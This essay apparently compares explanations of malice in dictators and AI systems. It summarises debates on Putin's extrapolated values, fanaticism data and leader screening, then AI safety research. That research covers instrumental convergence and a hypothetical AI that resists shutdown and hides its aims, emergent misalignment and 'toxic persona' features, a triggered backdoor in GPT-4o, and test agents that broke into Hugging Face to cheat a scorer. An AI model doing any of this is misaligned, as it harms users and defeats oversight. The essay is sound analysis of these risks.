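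The essay's title refers to "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and became wiser. Yudkowsky applied it to humanity, but Habryka applies it to Putin, with a powerful and obedient AI system to help him. He argues that Putin has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty, and would probably want a universe full of happy people. In his view, Putin might torment a hated enemy forever but would have little reason to make trillions of copies of that enemy, so the good would vastly outweigh the bad. Habryka says he is at least 90 per cent confident in this conclusion about Putin, and puts the chance that Putin actively enjoys other people's suffering at about 3 per cent.

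A selfish ruler who jails critics to stay in power would gain nothing from jailing them once his power was perfectly secure, and even a slight fondness for other people would then be enough to stop him. The same security could make a malicious ruler crueler, because he may have held back for fear of a revolt.

Several readers think that malicious rulers are more common than Habryka allows. Thane Ruthenis replies that many people enjoy terrorising others as well as being admired, so they want the suffering for its own sake. He adds that a very selfish ruler might never create the vast happy civilisation that is supposed to outweigh his victims' pain. Such a ruler might instead use most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court at his mercy. Ruthenis would currently prefer human extinction to Putin controlling such a system.

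In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a post replying to Habryka, one participant suggests that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure. If that were true, and sadists had the same twentyfold advantage as malevolent people in the earlier example, about one ruler in six would be more sadistic than empathetic. But both the 1 per cent and the twentyfold advantage are guesses, and some sadists are too impulsive to get far in politics.

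Another reader thinks Habryka makes hatred too rational. Someone obsessed with hating Bob would be furious that Bob could not suffer more, and might make copies of him because nothing else was left to do. Habryka calls this a dysfunctional loop that most people would want to escape if they thought about it calmly. The reader answers that such a person would realise calm thought might lead them to spare Bob, and would guard against that.

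Cruelty can also begin as a means and become an end. One commenter argues that Stalin's paranoia protected him from a coup, so he could hardly drop it once he was safe. Another thinks that many people come to value ruthlessness for itself after practising it long enough. Habryka replies that people get bored and can recognise which of their desires are accidents of circumstance. This seems plausible for someone who examines his own motives, but dictators are under little pressure to do so.

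Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that Putin would reflect much, since people dislike changing their minds and may ignore an AI system that tells them they are wrong. A dictator is also used to flatterers and may prefer an AI that flatters him. Habryka answers that Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have centuries to become wiser. But a person can become far more intelligent without ever asking whether his goals are good.

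Habryka concedes that in most worlds where someone like Putin gained total power, events would go much less wisely than in the case he describes. His argument is therefore mainly about an ideal process and gives little assurance about what a real dictator would do. He also compares Putin's rule with a universe left empty or filled with things no human would value. A reader could accept that comparison and still think a dictator with advanced AI would be a disaster.

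History offers few good tests of whether security makes rulers gentler, because there may never have been a dictator who was completely safe and knew it. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by 1929, but the worst of his purges came in the late 1930s, when he should have needed them less. This seems to suggest that security doesn't make rulers gentler, but he may not have felt secure, since a man surrounded by frightened people has no reliable way to find out who is loyal.

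### Fanaticism as a rival explanation

Althaus later co-wrote *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which gives ideas a larger role than his work with Baumann did. The essay defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Its main examples are Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism.

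The evidence is a list of mass killings since 1800. The 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people killed 266 million in total, 181 million of them in the ten worst events. Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten. They attribute the other two, the First World War and Leopold's rule in the Congo, mainly to rivalry between states and to greed. They also attribute 69 per cent of all deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones.

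These figures show that fanaticism often accompanies mass killing, but not that it matters more than personal malice. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the main examples in both essays, and the later one says that leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits. Counting deaths under malevolent leaders would probably give a similar total. The list also leaves out famines judged accidental, because it is meant to reveal what people intended.

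Many fanatics are willing to die for their cause, while malevolent people are generally self-centred. *David Althaus's Shortform* contrasts sadists, who enjoy making others suffer, with fanatics, who may believe it is morally good to make wrongdoers suffer. A fanatic who believes this wants the suffering for its own sake, so he is malicious even if he takes no pleasure in it and is kind to his friends.

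Some ordinary people seem to share this wish. The fanaticism essay reports a survey of 1,084 people on whether humanity should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed, chose "forever" again in a separate question, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the figure was between 19 and 25 per cent. If the sample was split evenly among the six countries, 11 per cent of one country's respondents would be only about 20 people. A survey answer also has no consequences, and some of these people might be horrified if they had to create hell.

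Althaus and his co-authors estimate that between 500 million and one billion people are fanatics, based mainly on survey responses supporting ideological violence. Habryka objects that the estimate does not match their own description of a fanatic as someone who has no doubts and defends his beliefs at all costs. He thinks almost nobody fits that description, and that most people who seem fanatical would change their views if those around them did. One defender of the essay agreed that its figure of 200 to 250 million fanatical Christians was too high under the strict description, and guessed that about a quarter of those people would meet it.

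If Habryka is right about followers, the character of leaders may matter more. People who take their beliefs from those around them could support a massacre under one leader and live peacefully under the next.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about how a ruler behaves.

| | Cruelty as a means of keeping power | Personal malice | Fanaticism |
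|---|---|---|---|
| When the ruler becomes secure | cruelty falls | it continues or grows | it continues while the hated group exists |
| Who suffers | rivals and possible rivals | people he resents or likes to hurt | groups that the doctrine condemns |
| Does the public need to know? | yes, if the aim is to frighten people | no | no |
| When a successor keeps the doctrine | it continues if he is equally insecure | it usually falls | it continues |

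Fanaticism is the explanation that best fits the Holocaust. The Nazis killed people who posed no threat to their rule, tried to keep the death camps secret, and murdered workers their war economy needed. Hitler had published his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he came to power. Personal malice could explain his hatred, but it does not easily explain why so many officials shared it.

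Fanaticism explains Stalin's terror less well. Althaus and Baumann note that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared his ideology but did far less harm. Stalin's malice or his fear of being overthrown could explain the difference. His successors had also lived through the terror, which gave them a personal reason not to bring it back. Different atrocities may have different causes, and a single atrocity may require a malevolent leader, fanatical followers and a threatened government all at once.

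A better test would compare rulers who fought their way to the top with those who inherited a throne. If malevolent people have an advantage in the struggle for power, the first group should be crueller on average, because inheritance does not select for ruthlessness. Researchers would have to compare rulers in similar danger, since a usurper usually has more enemies than an heir. They could also study what changed after leaders died of natural causes in office, because nobody chose the timing of those deaths and the doctrine and institutions at first stayed the same. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this method in 2005 and found that leaders affect economic growth, especially in autocracies. A similar study of repression would help show how much repression depends on the individual ruler.

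Hindsight is harder to remove, but raters could judge leaders' personalities from letters and speeches written before they took power, with the names taken out. Other researchers could then check whether the scores predicted later killings. Raters would easily recognise the most famous dictators, so the study would work better with obscure ones. There is little evidence so far. According to *What is malevolence?*, an overview of dark traits, almost no published research has studied malevolence with humanity's long-term future in mind.

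### Screening leaders for dark traits

Althaus and Baumann suggest screening people for dark traits before they get great power. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions making "non-malevolence" a condition of political office or of influence over powerful new technologies. There is precedent for intrusive checks when the stakes are high, since people who apply for top-secret clearance already accept interviews with former spouses and neighbours.

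A trusted test could help even where many people already suspect the truth. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Others saw the danger but could not prove it, and a leader's supporters can dismiss such warnings as slander. If a test result were public, everyone would learn it at once, which would make it easier for them to act together.

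No existing test reliably identifies malicious people who seek power. Most current measures are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent sadist who wants to be president will not admit to enjoying other people's pain. Former colleagues might know better, but he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans that detect pleasure at another person's suffering might be harder to fake, but scientists would have to develop them using known psychopaths, many of whom are in prison. The most dangerous ones have enough self-control to avoid both prison and a diagnosis, so the research could miss them. A common psychopathy checklist also adds points for impulsiveness, so a cold and disciplined person can score lower than a reckless one.

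Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of malevolent people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. If 1 per cent of 10,000 candidates are malevolent, it flags 90 malevolent people and 495 others, so about 85 per cent of those rejected are not malevolent. If 9 per cent are malevolent, as in the earlier example of people who seek supreme power, it flags 810 malevolent people and 455 others. Testing a few people who are close to great power therefore makes more sense than testing the public, though more than a third of those rejected would still not be malevolent.

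In the second case, screening would reduce the malevolent share of the remaining candidates from 9 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if most malevolent candidates learned to cheat and the test caught only 30 per cent of them, the share would still be about 7 per cent. The malevolent candidates who passed would be the best liars, and they would be officially certified as having good character.

Governments could also abuse the test. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with a form of schizophrenia that hardly anyone outside the Soviet bloc recognised, and the authorities used the diagnosis to lock them up. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could similarly brand its opponents as psychopaths. A dictator would control the examiners, so screening would be most reliable in countries with independent courts and free elections, which are already better at restraining bad leaders.

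Even a perfect test for malevolent traits would miss a sincere fanatic with an ordinary personality, or a ruler who became cruel only because he was afraid of losing power. Courts, elections and limits on what one person can order restrain all these rulers, malevolent or not, without anyone having to diagnose them. Althaus and Baumann themselves think that many of the most promising political safeguards against malevolent leaders may be existing institutions like these.

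## The view that a powerful AI need not be malicious to be dangerous

An AI system might have none of the human motives that drive dictators and terrorists. On the fourth view, a capable enough system could kill everyone without wishing anybody harm, because people interfered with its goal. Those who hold this view worry mostly about indifferent agents, since a goal picked at random is very unlikely to be malicious.

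### Why almost any goal gives a reason to take resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky put the argument to the economist Bryan Caplan in 2016 as three premises and a conclusion. The first premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever machine will not automatically be kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for many of the same means. The third is that AI systems might gain ability very fast and end up far ahead of people. Yudkowsky concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem that somebody has to solve.

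Instrumental convergence explains how an AI could harm people without hating them. The paperclip maximiser could use money, factories, better versions of itself and the atoms in human bodies to make paperclips. It would resist being switched off even if nobody had given it a wish to survive, because it couldn't make paperclips while off. Yudkowsky added that it would try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and would hide its real aims until it was almost certain to win.

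Suppose such a system controls 100 units of land, and people need 10 of them to grow food. The number of paperclips it makes each day is ten times the square root of the land it uses, so each extra unit of land adds less than the one before. It makes about 95 paperclips a day with 90 units, and 100 if it uses all the land. Taking the farmland would therefore raise its output by about 5 per cent and starve everyone. A system that gave people's lives any serious weight would leave the farmland alone. An indifferent system would take it even for a gain of 0.001 per cent, and a malicious one would take it even if that reduced its output.

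The AI researcher Stuart Russell has observed that when a system's goal depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about those others. In the example, the goal leaves out food.

Giving an AI a modest goal does not obviously make it safe. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his example of a system whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips. Once it has made them, it may be 99.9 per cent sure that there are ten. Better instruments would make it 99.99 per cent sure, and its goal sets no limit on the resources it can use to become more certain, so it could go on building counting equipment indefinitely. Bostrom also considers a system told to make people smile, which does so by operating on their facial muscles. The system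 may know what its designers meant and still do this, because its goal is only to produce smiles.

Readers of the guide raised two good objections. One reader said designers could ask for ten paperclips and tell the system to stop there, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. A system that couldn't understand that condition presumably couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. This objection is stronger now, because language models plainly do understand such conditions, but it leaves open whether training can make a system care about them. Another reader noted that people rarely maximise anything. They settle for an option that is good enough, because thinking takes effort. A machine might do the same if its goal penalised using time and electricity, but the ten-paperclip system's goal does not.

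### Wiener's two opponents

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, described two kinds of devil in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). His distinction helps to classify the indifferent machine. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who is determined to win and will use any trick to do so. The Augustinian devil is merely disorder, and is named after St Augustine, who thought of evil as a lack of good instead of a power in its own right. Wiener thought that scientists face the Augustinian kind, because nature can be very hard to understand, but its workings don't change once someone has discovered them.

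Facing an opponent calls for different habits than studying nature. Wiener observed that a chess player is only as good as his worst moments, because the opponent will exploit a single mistake, whereas a scientist can blunder for months and still succeed on one good day, because nature does not exploit his mistakes. He thought this made scientists rather naive when dealing with people who schemed against them.

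An indifferent AI system has no ill will, like the Augustinian devil, but a capable one would adapt to obstacles as a Manichaean opponent does. A system trying to avoid correction could learn where engineers look for faults and behave well there, which a crack in a bridge cannot do. Its lack of malice would therefore do little to make it easier to control.

Wiener also warned in 1960 that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

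### The step from a reason to a takeover

Caplan accepted that an indifferent machine would have reasons to hurt people, but he considered "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He argued that Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise, that AI systems have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible only because governments would build such systems on purpose, and he thought the systems would be no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

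The argument has a gap, because other reasons may outweigh a reason to take resources. A company could use its rival's factory, but it hardly ever tries to seize one, since trade is cheaper and the police would intervene. Suppose a system gets 10 units of what it wants by working with people, 1,000 by taking over, and nothing if it tries to take over and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1 per cent, or above 50 per cent if a takeover would bring only 20 units. The argument therefore applies only to a system that is very likely to win, or one whose goal keeps benefiting from more resources.

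A slight concern for people could also be enough to prevent the worst outcome. If the system counted each death as a loss of one millionth of a unit, killing eight billion people would be a loss of 8,000 units, and the system would refuse to do it for a gain of 1,000 even if success were certain. This reverses the earlier result that a tiny amount of ill will can justify a huge massacre, and it depends on the same doubtful assumption that each death counts equally however many people die.

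Supporters of the argument reply that the obstacles in this example come from the machine's weakness. Law and retaliation deter a company because it might lose, so they would not deter a system that was nearly certain to win. The speed of progress therefore matters, and Caplan doubted that it would be fast. He wrote in 2016 that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so his scepticism about the pace looks weaker, but this does not show what goals future machines will have.

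Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Caplan disagreed because he thought a paperclip maximiser cleverer than people would be harmless, that no machine would become much cleverer than people, or that nobody would build such a thing by accident. One commenter pointed out that the last answer would be hard for Caplan to defend, because he accepted instrumental convergence, which implies that dangerous systems are easy to make by accident. Another, who repairs software, added that every large program has bugs, and that although he can usually fix the damage by restoring a backup, there is no backup of the world.

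The reply about accidents is good, but it doesn't show that the accidents are likely. A slight concern for people protects them only if training produces it, and only if it is for actual people rather than something that resembles their happiness on a measuring instrument. Whether training will do this depends on how AI systems learn, so it can't be settled by the argument from goals alone.

Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of one species of primate. Being smart, he says, is not the same as wanting something. Yudkowsky would agree, since this is close to the orthogonality thesis. The paperclip system has no desire to dominate anybody and takes control only because control is useful. Pinker's objection counts against the idea that intelligence brings ambition,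 but instrumental convergence does not rely on that idea.

### Byrnes's case for expecting ruthlessness

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to fill the gap in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay from early 2026. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability. Byrnes expects ASI to lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it, with "callous indifference" to whether anyone lives or dies, unless somebody first invents a way to prevent this. He uses "sociopath" to describe a selfish or indifferent agent, not a malicious one.

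Byrnes writes the essay as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. He begins by agreeing that it would be strange for a mind picked at random to be ruthless, but nobody will pick one at random. A system that could found companies or invent new sciences would have to find the few actions that work among an astronomical number of possible ones. Byrnes thinks there are only two ways it could do this in practice.

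One is consequentialism, by which he means that the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. This is how reinforcement learning works, where a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn a high score. Such programs are known for earning the score in ways their designers did not want. In an example collected by Google DeepMind, researchers trying to get a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it based on the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Byrnes says that these methods turn innocent goals into alarming ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the chance that the human is happy, perhaps by drugging him, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

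The other answer is that language models imitate people. They learn mainly by predicting what people write, and Byrnes thinks they get nearly all their abilities this way. Most people are not ruthless, so a model that imitates them won't be ruthless by default.

He does not find this reassuring. People invented language, science and industry without any training data from a more advanced species, and he thinks imitation alone could never go that far. He expects developers to want machines that can make such advances, because the market for them would be enormous. They will either add full consequentialism to language models or replace them with something that has it. In both cases the AI will be ruthless unless someone has learned how to prevent it.

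Humans are the obvious counterexample, since we pursue goals and are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave us social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to give a machine anything equivalent. This is a fair answer, but it makes his conclusion depend on engineers failing to solve a problem that evolution solved, at least roughly.

One commenter further argues that if a language model has absorbed something like human social instincts from human writing, it might invent new things in the way decent people do. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed inside a simulated world. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, because errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right. He believes they could do this only by testing ideas against their consequences,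 and that over the centuries the influence of this testing would far outweigh what the models had learned from people. The commenter could reply that human scientists also test their ideas this way without becoming sociopaths, and neither can point to an experiment that settles the disagreement.

Present systems are also less purely imitative than Byrnes's division suggests, because developers now give language models a good deal of reinforcement learning after the initial training. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated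 to deceive humans. This harm was instrumental, which gives Byrnes some support, although pursuing a test score is very different from being indifferent to whether people live.

### Extinction with and without intent

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans. They first ask whether anybody meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one. They tell a story for each category, and the stories show that the intention to kill has little to do with malice.

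| Whose intention | What happens in the story | What the killers want |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Machines run the economy and cover farmland with solar panels, and most people starve | Production |
| States | Automated defences escalate a border conflict into a world war | Security and a show of strength |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine | A bargaining chip |
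| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a global attack with AI in simulated worlds | Justice for past evils, a fresh start without humans, an end to suffering, or power |
| AI systems | Ruling AI systems harvest people as building material and fuel | Raw materials |

The story about individuals is the only one in which the killers might want death or suffering for its own sake, and even there, someone who wants to end all suffering acts from a kind of compassion. The story about AI systems is almost identical to the paperclip example. Critch and Tsimerman count the deaths in it as intended because the systems kill people deliberately, even though they do it for materials. They count the deaths as unintended when the same sort of machine takes the farmland and lets people starve.

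This distinction matters in law and in much moral philosophy, where killing someone as a means is usually worse than letting him die as a side effect. It matters less for an indifferent AI, whose attitude towards people is the same whether it kills them for their atoms or takes the land they need. Its choice depends on which is more useful. Critch and Tsimerman also apply the legal doctrine of transferred intent, so they treat the killing of nearly everyone as intended even if the plan was to kill only some people. A government that only wanted to defeat its neighbour could therefore fall into the same broad category as a cult that wanted everyone dead.

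The taxonomy is more useful for identifying who would have to be stopped than for identifying what they want. The paper presents its stories as possibilities to avoid and doesn't estimate how likely each one is, so it provides no evidence that the unintended story is the most likely.

### The sign error of 2019

The argument so far concerns indifferent machines. Some experiments, however, have produced AI systems that at least talk as though they want harm, and the first well-known case arose by accident.

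In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. They described the mishap in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Human raters compared samples of text, a second program learned to predict their ratings, and the training rewarded GPT-2 for scoring well. A penalty kept the text close to ordinary English, since a model that cares only about its score can drift into gibberish. In simplified form:

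reward = predicted rating − penalty for unnatural text

While tidying the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced nonsense, because the penalty for unnatural text would have become a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled for the penalty and left only the rating upside down:

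reward = −predicted rating − penalty for unnatural text

The model therefore wrote fluent English that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only after training had finished.

This was close to a real negated utility function, and it meets the condition described earlier for an accident of this kind, since the ranking of outcomes flipped while the system stayed competent. But the negated function only predicted raters' marks, and GPT-2 had no plans beyond the next words. If the raters had given their lowest marks to bad grammar, it would have written bad grammar. The episode shows that a single slip can turn a system towards what people dislike most. It is little evidence about whether such a system would seek to hurt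 anyone, because GPT-2 could only write.

### Emergent misalignment

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for programming help, each followed by code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. None concerned violence, politics or the future of humanity.

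The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected group of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 per cent for the original model, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. It might answer that AI should enslave humanity when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it sometimes gave dangerous advice to bored or unhappy users. Betley and colleagues named this broader change emergent misalignment.

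They trained other versions of the model to find the cause. One learned from the same kind of requests, answered with secure code, and gave no harmful answers. Another learned from the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security. This version gave almost no harmful answers either, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause them. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was quietly giving the code to someone who had not asked for it and might be harmed by it.

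Another version, trained to comply with harmful requests, became much more likely to do so but seldom produced anything malevolent unprompted. The model trained on insecure code still refused many such requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a greater tendency to comply with harmful requests.

The effect varied by model and by question. GPT-4o's rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set of questions chosen in advance, compared with about 20 per cent on the selected questions. On the selected questions, the rate was around 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The *Nature* version reports rates as high as 50 per cent with a more recent model. Stronger models may be more susceptible, which would be a bad sign, but these models also differ in many other ways.

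### The villain inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice as well as bad code. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then trained copies of the model on them. The copies trained on correct answers stayed normal. Every set of incorrect advice led to broad misalignment, and subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

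Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment without showing a model any examples of bad answers. They gave o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, a simple numerical reward for being wrong. Such a reward carries very little information, so they inferred that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contained something for the training to draw on.

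To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features, which researchers can try to interpret. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after the bad training, picked the 1,000 features out of 2.1 million whose activity had increased most, and turned each one up to see what it did. Ten had a strong effect on harmful behaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and turning it down made the damaged models behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

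Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including nasty ones, from the text it first trains on. When it is later trained to give bad advice, the easiest adjustment is to become more like a character who would give such advice. That character would say other bad things too, so the change spreads to other topics. The written reasoning of o3-mini fits this account. When rewarded for wrong answers, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

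*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues working with Anthropic, reports a similar result using a different method. The researchers instructed a model to be evil, then instructed it not to be, and called the average difference in its internal activity a persona vector. When they fine-tuned models on flawed data, how far a model moved along the "evil" vector correlated closely with how evil its answers became. Adding the vector during training made the finished model less evil, apparently because the model no longer had to move in that direction itself to fit the data.

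In this line of research, "evil" means malice in the strict sense. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which extracts such vectors for several personalities, defines the evil one as trying to make humans suffer "out of malice and hatred" and taking satisfaction in their pain. But the researchers obtain the vector by asking a model to play an evil character, so it represents the model's idea of such a character.

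The measure of harmful answers also includes answers that aren't malicious. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows a malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promotes something illegal or unethical. An answer that suggests robbing a bank meets the second criterion even if it shows no ill will. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. The overall percentage of misaligned answers may therefore not show whether a model sounded hateful, greedy or just reckless.

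### Replications and their limits

Later studies have reproduced the basic effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. Between 16.67 and 35 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. Copies trained on good advice never exceeded 0.42 per cent, which is one answer in the roughly 240 behind each figure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0 to 40.7 per cent in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, after training on risky financial advice.

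Vetter and colleagues also looked for the villain's origins by searching a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features behind the harmful answers. They found descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, stories of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Models trained directly on these pages often became incoherent but hardly ever gave answers that were both coherent and harmful. When another AI model wrote new questions and answers based on the pages, models trained on those gave misaligned answers up to about 11 per cent of the time. Training on questions and answers based on random pages had a weaker effect.

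So villainous content contributes something, but only in the form of an assistant answering a user, or perhaps in the style of AI-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the later training may attach a character the model already knows to its role as an assistant. They did not test whether pages like these taught the models this character, because adding such pages to a model's early training, or removing them, was beyond their computing budget. The million pages also came from a substitute collection, because the companies have not published the models' early training text.

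Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the change also varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. This is more like a latent tendency that some questions bring out than a new purpose that governs everything the model does.

There is also some reason to doubt the standard test, in which another language model judges answers to eight open-ended questions against fixed cut-offs. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this is unrealistic and sensitive to the choice of cut-off. In a related study, the same kind of judge agreed with two human readers on more than 90 per cent of answers, so the effect probably isn't an error in the judging. The small number of questions is the bigger problem, since some of them, such as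 one about what the model would do if it ruled the world, practically invite a villainous reply.

### Wanting harm and playing someone who does

A language model that announces its hatred of humanity may be playing a part, like an actor playing Iago, without wanting anyone to suffer. Much of the evidence supports this, since the answers are theatrical and the features behind them respond to fiction and sarcasm. A capable agent that really wanted to hurt people would also have good reason to hide it when a stranger asked for its philosophical views.

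The change is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned by learning insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code, and its harmful answers almost disappeared. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well. This suggests that the hostility was shallow, but it doesn't prove that the model had no wish to harm, because fine-tuning alters the model itself and could have removed a real wish.

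A model playing a villain in conversation produces nasty sentences, but the same model with access to a company's files might delete them because the character would. The company's loss would be the same as if the model were malicious. The model's later behavior should help distinguish the two cases, since a model that wished to cause harm should do so when it had the opportunity, while one playing a role should do so when cues called for it.

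This suggests an experiment. Give a model repeated choices between an option that earns it 5 points and gives a user 5, and one that earns it 4 and leaves the user with nothing. If points are what it values for itself, taking the second option is spite, and by the formula for the weight on others it implies a weight below −0.2. The choice alone would not be enough, because a villain in a story would make it too. The researchers would have to change the surroundings:

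- They could present the choice as a dull accounting task with nothing in the wording to suggest evil. A wish to harm should survive this, and a role should fade.
- They could tell the model convincingly that some recipients are real and others imaginary. A malicious agent should pay more to hurt the real ones, whereas a performer would have little reason to distinguish them.
- They could block the easy way to do harm and see whether the model looks for another over a long task, even one that requires it to be helpful for a while.

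The usual tests of emergent misalignment cannot show any of this, because they only record a model's answers to questions. They don't measure whether the model would give something up to do harm, or whether it would keep trying.

Even in these experiments, a model could play a patient villain who hides his intentions and makes sacrifices to hurt real people so well that its behaviour would be indistinguishable from that of an agent that wants harm. Researchers could turn down the model's internal toxic persona feature and see whether the harmful plans vanish while the model stays just as capable. If they did, the feature would be the cause of the plans. That would still not settle whether having the feature active amounts to wanting harm, which may depend more on what "want" means than on facts about the model.

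Keeping villainous prompts away from a model may not make it safe, even if it does harm only when something cues the role, because the cue can be an arbitrary string of characters that only the person who trained the model knows. Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions too, but only when the trigger was present. Anyone who tested it without the trigger would have found an ordinary, helpful assistant.

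## How common the wish to harm is, and whether intelligence reduces it

Economists have been giving people a similar choice since the late 1990s. They give volunteers money and let them destroy someone else's, often at their own expense. A selfish person would never pay to do this, because he gains nothing from it.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, ran an early experiment of this kind at Warwick University. The 116 participants, mostly students, sat in groups of four behind screens and first built up winnings by betting. The rules favoured two of the four, who could bet more in each round and then received an extra gift. Everyone knew that these two had the advantage only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. The favoured two started the last stage with about £11 each, and the other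 two with about £6. Each participant could then anonymously destroy as much of the others' winnings as they liked. Destroying a pound cost them 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session.

In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, 62.5 per cent of participants paid to destroy some of other people's earnings, and on average people lost almost half of what they had earned. Someone who pays 25 pence to destroy a stranger's pound must put a weight below −0.25 on the stranger's earnings relative to their own, though at the lowest price, 2 pence, any weight below −0.02 is enough. Zizzo and Oswald had assumed that the highest price would nearly stop the destruction. It reduced the amount people destroyed, but there was no clear link between the price and whether they destroyed anything.

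Some participants may have misunderstood the rules. In about half the sessions, the experimenters explained the rules again aloud and checked that each person understood them. Among people who seemed to understand, 58 per cent destroyed money after this explanation and 67 per cent did so without it, but the average amount destroyed was higher with the explanation. Confusion therefore explains only a small part of the result.

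Resentment explains more of the destruction. Most participants took at least as much from the richest player as from the next richest, and those without the advantage destroyed more of the money that others had received as gifts than of the money they had won by betting. The favoured players seem to have been retaliating in advance for attacks they expected. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* removed that motive by letting only one randomly chosen person's decision take effect. The person whose decision counted could therefore lose nothing to the others, yet almost half the participants still paid to destroy money.

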